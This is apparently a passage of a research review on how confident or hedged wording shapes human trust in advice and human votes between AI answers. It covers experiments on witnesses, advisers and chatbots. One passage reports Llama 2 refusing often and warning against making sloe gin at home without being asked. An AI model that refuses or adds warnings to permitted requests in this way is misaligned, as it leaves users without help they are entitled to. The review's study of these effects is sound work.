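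In the second experiment, 103 participants judged two witnesses who contradicted each other about a car accident, a task close to a pairwise comparison. At first, participants found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they had been doing earlier that day, they found the uncertain witness more credible. These errors weren't about the accident, so participants must have taken them as a sign of how much to trust each witness in general.

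The same mistake should lower a listener's trust in a confident witness more than in an unsure one. Suppose a careful witness is right 95% of the time when certain and 60% of the time when unsure, while a careless witness is right 60% of the time however certain they sound. When they sound certain, the careful witness is wrong 5% of the time and the careless one 40%, so a confident error multiplies the odds that the witness is careless by eight. When they hedge, both are wrong 40% of the time, so a hedged error leaves those odds unchanged. If the listener initially thinks the witness is equally likely to be careful or careless, a confident error lowers the expected accuracy of the witness's next confident claim from 78% to 64%. After a hedged error, the expected accuracy of the next hedged claim stays at 60%.

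With these numbers, the confident witness keeps a small part of the lead, but the participants reversed their ranking. They may have thought less of careless witnesses than I assumed in the arithmetic, or they may have resented the overclaiming itself.

*The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)* (MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney, 2008) describes two experiments in which people chose between opposing witnesses to a car accident. Neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom people believed. Credibility depended on calibration, and ultimately on whether the witness had been justified in believing what they said. Pozzi and Mazzarella report that, in that research, a confident witness who had made an error regained credibility once the error turned out to be understandable.

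They tested the same point in two experiments of their own. Trust in a speaker who had been confident and wrong recovered when listeners learned that the speaker had good evidence. Their example is a witness who confidently identifies the wrong passenger in a car because the passenger has an identical twin. Weak evidence damaged trust in a speaker who had been confident and right, as when a witness names the correct passenger but could only have seen the person's back. Listeners can evidently judge a speaker by the grounds for a claim rather than by tone or outcome, if somebody tells them what the grounds were.

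Judging calibration also takes effort. In four experiments, *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* compared adults with children aged five and six. Both groups used a speaker's confidence and accuracy, but only the adults marked down speakers whose confidence didn't match their accuracy. The adults became worse at judging calibration when they had to do a second task at the same time. A paid rater hurrying through a long queue of answers may well have the same difficulty.

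### What people do when checking costs something

Price and Stone's students stuck with an overconfident adviser, while Tenney and colleagues' participants turned against an overconfident witness. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, suspected that calibration had been easier to judge in the witness experiments. They tested this by varying how easily people could check calibration.

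Sah and colleagues asked participants to estimate people's weights from photographs of the head and shoulders. Participants assigned probabilities to 14 ten-pound bands, received an adviser's estimate, and could then revise their own. More accurate estimates earned them more tickets in a lottery for $100 prizes. The adviser, who had supposedly seen a full-body picture, named one band and stated a confidence level, which averaged either 95% or 30%. The researchers set confidence and accuracy independently, so a highly confident adviser could be wrong five times in a row.

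In the first study, 184 participants estimated weights from ten photographs and learned the true weight after each of the first five. When the adviser had been accurate on those five, participants gave the confident adviser an average credibility rating of 4.00 and the unconfident one 3.67. When the adviser had been inaccurate, they rated the confident one lower, at 2.23 compared with 2.84. This pattern agrees with the witness experiments.

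The second study, with 377 participants, had three conditions: free feedback on the adviser's accuracy, no feedback, or feedback at a price of one lottery ticket per photograph. Besides credibility, Sah and colleagues measured how far people moved their estimates towards the advice, where 0 means they ignored it and 1 means they adopted it completely:

| Feedback on accuracy | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
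|---|---|---|
| Free (first study) | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Free (second study) | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| At a price | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

Confidence made a statistically significant difference only in the last two rows. Without feedback, people moved almost all the way to the confident adviser's estimate, whether or not it was right. But Sah and colleagues analysed each condition separately, and the difference between conditions is less certain than it looks in the table. By a rough calculation from their statistics, the effect of confidence was 0.24 larger without feedback than with free feedback in the same study, with a standard error of about 0.13, which is just short of statistical significance. The first study strengthens the case for a difference. Its figures in the table come from the last five photographs, when the adviser was always right and no longer stated a level of confidence,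 but Sah and colleagues found no significant effect of confidence in the first five either.

When feedback had a price, 53% of the participants with an unconfident adviser bought it at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident adviser. So people were less likely to check the advisers whose errors would have misled them most. Players in Zhou and colleagues' trivia game similarly looked up hedged answers and relied on the others. Among people who bought no feedback, the confident adviser moved estimates by 0.83 and the unconfident one by 0.42. Among buyers, the confident adviser moved them by 0.67 and the unconfident one by 0.68. But participants chose whether to buy, so the buyers may have been more sceptical to begin with.

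The others may have been acting reasonably. One ticket was half the maximum anyone could earn on a photograph, and someone who hears "95%" from a better-informed adviser should move further toward the advice than someone who hears "30%", unless they have reason to doubt the number. Sah and colleagues' participants had no such reason, because nobody had told them that confidence and accuracy were unrelated.

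People's ratings of the advisers did not match how they used the advice. Without feedback, they rated a confident, accurate adviser at 3.54, well below the 4.41 they gave when they could see the adviser's accuracy. Yet they moved their estimates about as far in both cases (0.89 and 0.84). People may therefore express reservations about a confident source and still follow it, which is a reason not to use credibility ratings as a stand-in for choices.

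### "I am not sure" and "a 57% chance"

An adviser can express uncertainty about an outcome without expressing self-doubt. For example, a forecaster who gives a team a 57% chance of winning may be entirely confident in that forecast. Gaertig and Simmons distinguished this uncertainty from self-doubt in their 2018 article *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, which covered 11 experiments with 4,806 participants, according to LSJ's *confident advisers valued over certain ones*.

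In the first six experiments, online workers predicted the results of that day's basketball or baseball games and earned more if they were right. Each game came with advice from a different person, and all of it was good, because it was based on betting markets. Gaertig and Simmons varied whether the adviser expressed self-doubt and, separately, whether the advice left the outcome open. Participants rated how persuasive the advice was and how knowledgeable, competent, credible and trustworthy the adviser seemed. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) and the blog post *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022) give the wordings and results:

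| Wording | Rating compared with "The Cubs will win" |
|---|---|
| "I am not sure, but I think the Cubs will win" | Lower |
| "The Cubs will probably win" | Lower |
| "I am 57% confident that the Cubs will win" | Same |
| "The Cubs are more likely to win" | Same or higher |
| "There is a 57% chance that the Cubs will win" | Higher |
| "There is about a 57% chance that the Cubs will win" | Higher |

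Participants also gave higher ratings to advisers who opened with "I am very confident that". In EMBER, by contrast, LLM judges mostly marked down answers with such strengtheners. When the task was to predict a score, a range such as 197 to 217 points did no worse than a single number. Participants followed uncertain advice as often as certain advice when making their own predictions.

In two further experiments, people chose between two advisers. When one said flatly what would happen and the other gave an approximate chance, people chose the one giving the chance about 83% of the time, whether it came first or second: 82.4% chose the second adviser when it gave the chance, and 16.2% did when it made the flat prediction. Overall, the odds were roughly 5 to 1 against the flat prediction, or a *b* of about −1.6. People also chose advice in the form "more likely to win" more often than a flat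 prediction.

This is the most direct evidence that people don't simply pick whatever sounds most certain. However, the two forecasts differ in content as well as phrasing, so they aren't a minimal pair. "About a 57% chance" contains information that "will win" leaves out, and a bettor would pay for it. "Will win" also claims more than any honest forecaster could, because nobody can know the result of a baseball game in advance. *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* likewise raises the possibility that complete certainty isn't credible.

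The choice experiments did not include advice that expressed self-doubt. Nobody was asked to choose between "The Cubs will win" and "I am not sure, but I think the Cubs will win", though the ratings suggest that most people would have chosen the first. Datta and Baitalik's hedges, "I think" and "probably", are much closer to the wordings that lowered ratings than to those that raised them. So the finding that people like uncertain advice is no reason to expect them to like the hedged answers in PolyJudge-Uncertain.

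The results are also more consistent with Price and Stone's than they first appear. In a laboratory experiment, Gaertig and Simmons found that the preference for uncertain advice over certain advice grew with the stated probability. Price and Stone's students likewise preferred larger stated probabilities to smaller ones. The new finding is that people don't like a flat prediction best, even though it amounts to 100%. They seem to take a stated probability as the result of analysis and a flat prediction as a boast, at least for ball games.

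### Uncertainty about the world and uncertainty about oneself

Psychologists call "It is uncertain" an expression of external uncertainty and "I am uncertain" an expression of internal uncertainty. In an experiment with 259 participants, Lohre (2020) found that people who expressed external uncertainty about a choice seemed more competent than people who expressed internal uncertainty. The difference was 0.97 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen rating from the external group would be higher than one from the internal group about three times in four. The experiment found no such gap for expressions of certainty.

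Lohre's participants also expected more information to reduce internal uncertainty but leave external uncertainty unchanged. This may explain why expressing self-doubt hurts advisers so much. "I am not sure" suggests that the adviser could have found out and didn't, whereas "there is a 57% chance" suggests that there was nothing more to find out. The sports experiments mostly fit this explanation, since participants rated the same percentage higher when it was given as a chance of winning than as the adviser's own confidence. "Probably" fits less well, because it seems to describe the game, yet it lowered ratings while the equally vague "more likely" did not.

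For questions with settled answers, this distinction largely disappears. "There is a 90% chance that the capital of Mauritania is Nouakchott" is phrased as external uncertainty, but the capital isn't a matter of chance. A reader will take the 90% as a sign of the speaker's own uncertainty, and may think less of the speaker for it. People may therefore judge probabilities less favourably in trivia answers than in sports predictions.

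Later work supports the finding that people accept uncertainty about outcomes. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, ran 12 preregistered studies with 17,615 participants. People first predicted a sports result, a number of COVID-19 deaths or other people's preferences. They then saw a forecast from a statistical model or a human adviser, which gave either a best guess alone or a best guess with a range, such as a 75% chance that two football teams would score between 30 and 60 points in total. In 11 of the 12 studies, people were more inclined to use the forecast when it came with a range, though the difference was not always statistically significant. If ranges made no difference, at least 11 of 12 studies would lean that way only about three times in a thousand.

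The best guess was the same in both conditions, so this design is closer to a minimal pair than the choice between two sports advisers. But the range still gives people useful information that a hedge such as "I think" does not. Gaertig and Simmons point out that people whose own guess falls outside the range may conclude that the mistake is theirs. Most of the forecasts also came from a statistical model, so any self-doubt is less of an issue.

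All of these averages may mask differences between people. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems with tempting wrong answers. People who did badly on it took high confidence as a sign of expertise. People who did well tended to take it as a sign of incompetence and to regard a moderately confident forecaster as more expert. This reversal appeared in both ratings of one forecaster and choices between forecasters. Price and Stone's third experiment had suggested that people who enjoy thinking were more drawn to the overconfident adviser, which is close to the opposite. Enjoying thinking and resisting a tempting wrong answer are different traits, so both findings can be right, but together they make it hard to say which raters would be less swayed by confidence.

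Palmeira and Heath's reversal also disappeared when the situation suggested that certainty was possible, as it does for questions about capital cities. Even a reflective rater has no reason to distrust someone who says flatly that the capital of Mauritania is Nouakchott.

### Two answers with nobody behind them

An anonymous answer in a blind vote has no track record, and the rater usually doesn't learn whether it was right. The closest match among these experiments is Sah and colleagues' condition without feedback, where confidence had its largest effect. Raters who don't know the subject and don't look it up are therefore likely to favour the answer that sounds surer. Self-doubt is also likely to count against an answer, since the words "I am not sure" are as visible in a chatbot's text as in an adviser's.

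The prediction changes when raters know that both answers are right. The closest parallel is advisers whom participants had seen to be accurate. Confidence raised these advisers' credibility by 0.33 points in Sah and colleagues' first study and by a statistically insignificant 0.14 in the free-feedback condition of their second. If raters treat answers as those participants treated advisers, their preference for the more assertive of two correct answers should be mild, far weaker than 1,276 wins in 1,280. But each participant saw only one adviser, so these figures compare averages from separate groups. A small difference in ratings could still produce a lopsided vote if most people shared it and had to pick a winner.

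For wrong answers, participants and the LLM judge had opposite preferences. In both studies, participants rated confident advisers who kept making mistakes about 0.6 points lower than unconfident ones, whereas GPT-4o-mini usually favoured the plain answer when it picked a winner between two wrong ones. But the participants were judging a person after five errors. If asked which of two wrong estimates was more correct, they might have had no preference, or the same one as GPT-4o-mini.

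Punishing overconfidence makes most sense when the speaker will give advice again. A rater who votes on one pair and never sees either model again gains little from it. In a long answer, though, readers can use one part to judge the rest. A reader who catches a confident mistake about a date may start to doubt the other claims, much as participants discounted the witness's account of the accident after an unrelated error. Palmeira and Heath found that forecasters also seem more expert when their confidence varies from one prediction to the next, so hedges might help a long answer that is firm on some points and hesitant on others. Neither effect can occur in an answer with a single claim, such as "I think it is Nouakchott."

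## Do people find fewer faults in AI answers that sound sure?

People who can't check advice tend to follow the adviser who sounds surer, and raters of AI answers are often in that position. A rater may score a confident answer highly because they missed a mistake in it or because they like how it reads. Careful fact-checking would catch the mistake but wouldn't change the rater's preference for confident writing. Most studies of single AI answers record only one of these two effects.

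### Hidden instructions to sound sure or unsure

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports the first known experiment on this question with AI text. Five language models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. For some outputs, the model was given a hidden instruction to write "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively"; for others, it was instructed to write cautiously, "as if you are unfamiliar with the topic". The remaining outputs had an instruction to use simple or complex language, or no added instruction. The 1,500 outputs received 7,200 annotations, including quality checks.

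Separate groups of crowdworkers scored the quality of each output from 1 to 5, marked its errors, and scored how assertive and complex it was. The quality scores measure preference, and the error marks measure perceived correctness. The three authors also checked 300 outputs for each type of error, to have a standard to compare the crowdworkers' marks against. The table leaves out refusals to answer. "Inconsistency" means misrepresenting the request, for example by changing a detail of the article in a summary.

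| Hidden instruction | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, authors | Inconsistency, crowdworkers | Inconsistency, authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The crowdworkers marked the fewest factual errors in the assertive outputs, where the authors found the most. The authors' rate implies about 11 factually wrong outputs for every one the crowdworkers marked in the assertive group, and fewer than two in the cautious group.

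The crowdworkers were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they had little time to do it. They earned £0.60 for checking a pair of outputs for seven types of error. Median pay across the experiments was just over £13 an hour, which suggests they spent less than three minutes on a typical pair.

Hosking and colleagues may have exaggerated the effect of tone by the way they combined the raters' marks. In an earlier experiment with a similar set-up, they took the majority verdict of four raters and counted a tie as half an error. Suppose each rater notices 40% of the errors in cautious text and 20% of those in assertive text. Combining the verdicts this way would give about 35% and 10%, so a twofold difference in what individual raters notice would look more than threefold.

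### Tone and content changed together

The instructions to be cautious or assertive changed the content of the models' answers as well as their tone. In one example, when a user asks how to make sloe gin, Cohere's model Command 52B gives a recipe under the assertive instruction. Under the cautious one, it writes that it knows little about sloe gin and describes how to make ordinary gin. Anyone who wanted sloe gin would prefer the recipe, whatever they thought of the tone.

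The cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues report that their conclusions about errors hold with or without the refusals. The remaining cautious outputs tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims. That may be why the authors found fewer mistakes in them, but it doesn't explain why the crowdworkers found more.

The authors' own marks are an imperfect standard. The authors knew what they were testing and could see each output's tone, and they acknowledge that their marks aren't strictly unbiased. They also checked only about 60 outputs per instruction. Their percentages match 6 factual errors in 48 cautious outputs and 14 in 57 assertive ones, a gap that could easily be chance. But even if both groups had the same true error rate, that wouldn't explain why the crowdworkers marked factual errors more than three times as often in the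 cautious outputs as in the assertive ones.

The raters saw two outputs from different models at once but marked each one separately. They could compare the two, as in a pairwise comparison, but didn't have to pick a winner.

### Overlooking an error and liking a style

Outputs that sounded more assertive also got higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.53 for complexity. Hosking and colleagues point out that assertiveness may make an answer seem better, or a better answer may seem more assertive. The wording of the rating form makes the second more likely, because raters had to judge how "assertive and persuasive" each response was. A good answer is usually more persuasive than a bad one, so some correlation with quality was almost guaranteed.

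The averages for each instruction are more informative, since the researchers chose the instructions. The assertive instruction raised quality scores slightly, while the cautious one produced the worst-rated outputs. This is more consistent with people disliking doubt than with people liking certainty, although refusals and off-topic answers must also have contributed to the low ratings.

Overlooked errors probably explain only a small part of the quality scores. Suppose each factual error a rater notices lowers an output's score by one point out of five. At the error rates crowdworkers reported, errors would lower the scores of assertive outputs by 0.02 points on average and those of cautious outputs by 0.07. At the authors' rates, the reductions would be 0.25 and 0.12. If raters caught every error, assertive outputs would therefore fall by only about 0.17 points relative to cautious ones.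 In the earlier experiment, factual errors had much less weight in people's quality scores than refusals did.

Raters may also find fewer faults in an answer because they already like it. In the earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues inserted responses that belonged to a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but also marked them as less factual, despite instructions to judge facts regardless of the request. Their poor overall impression of the responses seems to have lowered their factuality ratings.

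The marks for repetition show the same pattern. The authors found repetition in 10.5% of the assertive outputs, while the crowdworkers marked it in 1.2%. For cautious outputs, the figures were 4.2% and 2.3%. People can notice repetition without knowing any facts, so trust in confident claims can't explain this difference. A favourable impression that makes people read less critically could explain it. However, the 10.5% represents only about six outputs.

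A cleaner test would compare quality scores for assertive and cautious outputs that contain no errors. If raters still preferred the assertive ones, the reason would have to be style or usefulness. Hosking and colleagues don't report that comparison.

### Llama 2 and training on human preferences

At the same level of rated quality, outputs from Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat sounded the most assertive of the five models', and those from Cohere's Command 52B sounded the least assertive. Meta had trained Llama 2 with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to score well with a reward model. Cohere had trained Command on human preference scores without RLHF.

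Hosking and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence that RLHF raises assertiveness more than quality. But the two models also differ in size, maker and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF. The researchers suggest repeating the test with versions of the same base model. Two of the three authors work at Cohere, whose model did well in the comparison.

Assertive wording and reluctance to answer can also occur in the same model. Llama 2 refused 9.7% of the time across all the instructions, more often than any other model. Without any instruction about tone, its reply to the sloe gin question included a warning that making it at home might be illegal and advice against trying. Human feedback may therefore make a model sound surer on most subjects but more cautious about anything that looks risky.

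### Does a confident answer change what people believe?

Users, unlike crowdworkers paid to mark errors, have to decide whether to believe an answer. There is still little research on how an AI's expressed confidence affects users. The systematic review *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* found only three studies on the subject, with an average of 151 participants.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read questions and a model's explanations of its answers, then estimate the probability that each answer was right. Many of the questions were too hard for people without special training, so participants had to rely mostly on the explanations. With the models' ordinary explanations, which rarely signal doubt, participants overestimated how often the models were right.

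In a second experiment, the explanations opened with one of three levels of confidence: "I am not sure the answer is A", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure" (summary from UC Irvine, 2025). With each step up in confidence, participants thought the answer more likely to be correct. They also thought this of answers with longer explanations, even when the extra text didn't make the answer more accurate. When the wording matched the probability that the model assigned to its answer, participants became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

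The result shows that people pay attention to expressions of confidence, and that doing so can help them. But none of the three wordings is a plain statement, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect comes from people rewarding certainty and how much from them penalizing doubt.

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) did include a plain version of each AI response. A language model rewrote the plain version with hedges or with strengtheners such as "undoubtedly", keeping the content the same. The 304 participants used a slider to rate how far they believed a factual claim or agreed with an opinion, then read an AI response and rated it again on the same slider. The AI was always right on factual claims.

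| Wording of the AI's response | Average shift towards the AI's position | Responses after which people moved away from it | Influence that people reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 10.6 points | 22.7% | 56.7 out of 100 |
| Plain | 15.6 points | 17.6% | 63.1 out of 100 |
| Strengthened | 13.2 points | 17.5% | 61.9 out of 100 |

Plain responses changed people's beliefs most, followed by strengthened and then hedged ones. EMBER's LLM judges ranked the three kinds of wording in the same order, although their ranking reflected how they judged answers, not changes in belief. Plain responses also made people more likely to switch sides than hedged ones did, while strengthened responses had no clear effect on switching.

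Wu and colleagues tested plain and strengthened wording only against hedged wording, not against each other, so the advantage of plain over strengthened wording is less certain than the penalty for hedges. For responses with little detail, a rough calculation from their model puts that advantage at about twice its standard error. The hedges were also sometimes strong or odd. They included "I cannot provide a definitive answer", and one example reads "I believe it might be Rio de Janeiro" and then cites the Encyclopaedia Britannica.

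Belief can also change without any change in preference, and the reverse is also possible. A participant who was already sure that the 2016 Olympics took place in Rio can't become surer, but might still prefer the plain response.

### Hedges on right and wrong answers

A hedge that makes people less likely to believe an answer helps them when the answer is wrong but hurts them when it is right. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) measured this with a puzzle in which a human tells an AI which pieces to place. Each partner sees only part of what they need, so an instruction such as "place the pink spiral piece" may fit several pieces. 210 people took the human partner's role and read recorded exchanges. For each move, they rated how confident the AI sounded and how likely it was to have chosen the right piece, then decided whether to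 accept the move.

The AI had chosen the right piece only about 36% of the time. Participants who saw its original messages but not the board accepted 78% of its wrong moves and 79% of its right ones, so they couldn't tell the two apart. The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece and, for some participants, a hedge. One group saw hedges only on wrong moves. Another saw hedges based on the AI's measured uncertainty, which appeared on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones. The table compares the same moves with and without a hedge, using the first group for wrong moves and the second for right ones.

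| Move and message | Sounded confident (0–100) | Probably correct (0–100) | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, description only | 86.5 | 63.4 | 59% |
| Wrong, description and hedge | 36.3 | 46.1 | 34% |
| Right, description only | 87.5 | 81.9 | 87% |
| Right, description and hedge | 35.2 | 59.3 | 49% |

Hedges cut apparent confidence by about 50 points in both cases, but they cut perceived correctness by only 17 to 23 points. Participants evidently didn't treat the AI's apparent confidence as the probability that it was right. They still accepted far fewer hedged moves, including right ones. The figures for right moves come from only 13 moves, and Poelitz and colleagues treat those figures as descriptive.

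Another group saw the board alongside the original messages. They judged the AI about as confident as people without the board did (83.3 compared with 85.5) but accepted only 30% of its wrong moves. Confident wording therefore did not greatly hinder people from finding errors when they could check the moves. Seeing the board also made them more sceptical in general, since they accepted only 65% of the right moves.

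People seem to penalize doubt outside puzzles too. Poelitz and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024) in which "I'm not sure" made people less confident in an AI's answers and less likely to accept them, but didn't make people more accurate. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, report that the same experiment found a weaker effect when the AI wrote that "there is uncertainty". People likewise penalize human advisers more for admitting self-doubt than for describing an outcome as uncertain.

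Villavicencio and colleagues also show that measures of how people respond to AI answers don't always change together, so a study that recorded only agreement would have missed most of the effects they found. They gave 192 people medical questions with AI answers, half of them wrong, and displayed uncertainty scores instead of changing the wording. Scores on individual words made people agree with the AI more often. A single score for the whole answer didn't affect agreement but lowered people's confidence in their own answers. Scores on each step of the reasoning also lowered that confidence and made people less likely to check the facts elsewhere. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

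### Did people reject confident accusations?

One recent experiment seems to contradict the others. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people whether written accounts, such as a description of a car accident, were truthful. Each account came with a verdict from a fictitious AI lie detector, shown on a slider from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true). Participants answered on the same kind of slider. The more confidently the AI judged an account to be a lie, the further participants' answers were from its verdict.

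That measure can rise even when people are following the AI more closely. Suppose a participant starts at +25, since most people assume honesty, and always settles halfway between their own view and the AI's. A hesitant accusation of −5 brings them to +10, a deviation of 15. A confident accusation of −45 brings them to −10, a deviation of 35. The deviation more than doubles, even though only the confident accusation persuades them that the account is a lie.

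The same participant would deviate by 10 points from both a hesitant (+5) and a confident (+45) verdict of truthfulness. In the experiment, too, deviations grew with the AI's confidence for accusations but hardly varied for verdicts of truthfulness. This habit of compromise therefore reproduces the main pattern without any dislike of confidence. Counting how many people ended up on the AI's side of the midpoint at each level of confidence would show whether they really rejected the confident accusations.

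The evidence that people resist accusations is stronger. Participants moved an average of 19.4 points towards "truthful" when the AI called an account a lie, but only 5.3 points towards "lie" when it called one truthful. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people may be reluctant to accuse someone falsely, and that many overrate their own ability to spot lies. Neither reason applies to factual questions, such as what the capital of Mauritania is. The experiment also showed confidence as a position on a slider, so it provides little evidence of how people react to wording.

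### The same choice from a person and a machine

An AI can seem confident without using confident language. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026), participants watched an agent labelled as a person or a machine make a series of choices, with no statement of certainty or doubt, and rated how confident it seemed in each. The researchers matched the behaviour behind the two labels, so mainly the label differed.

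In the first experiment, 113 participants rated the supposed robot as more confident than the supposed person, at an average of 54.2 out of 100 compared with 45.7. The gap was smaller when the task was to say which of two countries has the larger population, at 63.2 for a computer algorithm and 59.1 for a person. There was no overall difference when the task was to recognise emotions in faces. Another experiment suggested that expected accuracy explains these results, because participants attributed more confidence to an algorithm that had earlier been more accurate, even though it was now only as accurate as its rival. People seem to expect machines to be good at factual tasks, and therefore to be sure of their answers.

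The same expectation may affect trust and reliance. Participants rated the machine as more trustworthy than a person in every factual and perceptual comparison. When advice contradicted their own choice, the odds that they changed their mind were about four times as high if the advice came from an algorithm.

If a chatbot's plain "It is Nouakchott" already sounds surer than the same words from a person, adding a strengthener can't make it sound much surer, but a hedge can make it sound much less sure. That would fit the trivia players in *Relying on the Unreliable*, who relied on plain and strengthened answers about equally but usually checked hedged ones. It would also fit the puzzle experiment, where the AI's original messages scored 85.5 for confidence. However, Colombatto and Fleming didn't vary wording, so their results don't test this directly. The AI label also can't favour either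 answer when a rater compares two chatbots, because it applies to both.

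## Do human votes between two AI answers favour the assertive one?

Several groups have studied large published collections of people's votes between two AI answers and found that the winning answers sound surer than the losing ones on average. The margin is small, though, and disappears in some collections. In most of these pairs, the answers differ in more than how sure they sound, so some hedged answers may have lost because their content was worse.

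### Hedges in the answers people rejected

Zhou and colleagues looked for strengtheners and hedges in four public datasets of paired texts. In each pair, a rater had chosen one text over the other.

| Texts containing | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% |
| A hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% |

Hedging and strengthening phrases were both slightly more common in the rejected texts. In direct comparisons, raters chose plain texts 9% more often than strengthened ones. They chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than strengthened ones.

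Zhou and colleagues don't say whether "9% less often" means that hedged texts won 91 times for every 100 losses, a split of about 48 to 52, or that the gap was nine percentage points, a split of 45.5 to 54.5. The second reading fits the table better. Under the first, hedges could be at most 0.45 points more common in rejected texts than in chosen ones, but the actual difference is 0.55.

On the second reading, a hedge divides a text's odds of winning by 1.2, which gives a *b* of about 0.18 in the choice model. GPT-4o's figure in EMBER was 0.6, and GPT-4o-mini's was 6.5 when the answers were equally correct.

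As with EMBER's pairs, the average understates how much wording matters between equally good answers. If the quality gaps have a standard deviation of 3 units, an overall split of 54.5 to 45.5 corresponds to about 59 to 41 when quality is equal, which is still far from unanimous. However, a text counts as hedged if it contains a single hedge, and one "possibly" in a long answer is much less noticeable than "I think" in a five-word reply.

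Plain texts also beat strengthened ones, so the raters don't seem to have preferred added certainty. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people are biased against hedges, not in favour of strengtheners. The reward model they tested ranked the three kinds of opening in the same order, but its developers trained it on these datasets, so its scores aren't independent evidence about people.

The three comparisons are also inconsistent with each other. If plain texts beat strengthened ones by 9 points and strengthened ones beat hedged ones by 8, plain texts should beat hedged ones by about 17 points, but they do so by only 9. Each comparison uses different questions and answers, so something besides wording must be affecting at least one of the results.

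The lead could reflect the quality of the answers. Suppose strengthened texts were right 53% of the time and hedged ones 32%, as in the exam test by Zhou and colleagues. If raters picked the right answer whenever they noticed that only one was right, and otherwise chose at random, they would need to notice just 38% of such cases to give strengthened texts an 8-point lead, without any bias about wording. The true gap in accuracy is probably smaller when both texts answer the same question, so raters would have to notice more of these cases, but quality could still explain much of the result.

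One of the four datasets is called "Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise", which suggests that a program rather than a person may have supplied some of the choices.

### How doubtful does a hedge have to sound?

People treat different hedges very differently. Players in the trivia game relied on hedged openings only about 10% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely from one opening to another. Each opening went to 25 people, so one person accounts for four percentage points of its rate.

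| Opening of the AI's answer | Players who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "Maybe it's" | 16% |
| "It is probable it's" | 24% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Plain statements averaged 86%. "I think", one of the hedges in PolyJudge-Uncertain, reduced the number of people who followed the AI by about half, and "I'm not sure, maybe" reduced it by nearly all. Most of the openings at the bottom of the full list hedge twice, by admitting doubt and adding "maybe". If an analysis of votes puts "I think" in the same category as "I'm not sure", its average won't accurately describe the effect of either phrase.

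In later versions of the game, new players quickly learned to treat wording as evidence of whether an answer was right. Over 50 rounds, they saw complete answers and found out after each decision whether the AI had been right. When strengtheners always came with right answers and hedges with wrong ones, players relied on 94% of the strengthened answers in the early rounds and 99% after 20 rounds. Their reliance on hedged answers fell from 7% to about 1%.

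In another version, the AI hedged five of its right answers during the first 20 rounds. Players made the correct decision only 66% of the time in those miscalibrated rounds, but 98% of the time once the hedges matched the errors again. When the AI instead gave five wrong answers with strengtheners, players were correct 76% of the time in the miscalibrated rounds and 86% afterwards, so confident mistakes did more lasting harm than unnecessary hedges.

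Half the answers were wrong, and these players won points by treating hedges as warnings, so they weren't expressing a taste for assertive phrasing. Someone who brings the same habit to a blind vote will mark down a hedged answer even when it is correct, and will get no feedback to correct the habit.

### Confidence in three collections of votes

Newer analyses cover more votes and more kinds of wording. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) had an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, pick which of two answers showed more of a given trait, then checked how often the human vote went to the same answer. The data included 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena, 10,000 from MultiPref, where experts and non-experts judged each pair, and about 8,000 from PRISM, which focuses on controversial subjects.

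They report agreement on a scale where 0 is what coin flips would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. The table converts this into the share of votes that went to the answer with more of the trait, leaving out pairs that showed no difference:

| Trait | Chatbot Arena | MultiPref | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes more confident statements | 61.5% | 64.5% | 61% |
| Acknowledges its limits or uncertainty more | 41% | 53% | 48% |
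| Is more factually correct | 67.5% | 75.5% | 75.5% |
| Is more verbose | 58% | 67.5% | 63.5% |

The more confident answer won in all three collections, while the answer that admitted more uncertainty clearly lost only in Chatbot Arena. This seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues, but both traits are broader than the use of strengtheners and hedges. An answer can be "more confident" without strengtheners if it is plain where the other hedges, or detailed where the other stays general. "Acknowledges its limits" would also cover a reminder that the writer is only an AI.

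Some of the confident answers were probably also better. Findeis and colleagues found that the answer Gemini labelled more confident also tended to be labelled more factually correct, though they warn that Gemini's biases may exaggerate that link. They didn't control for length, and longer answers did well in all three collections.

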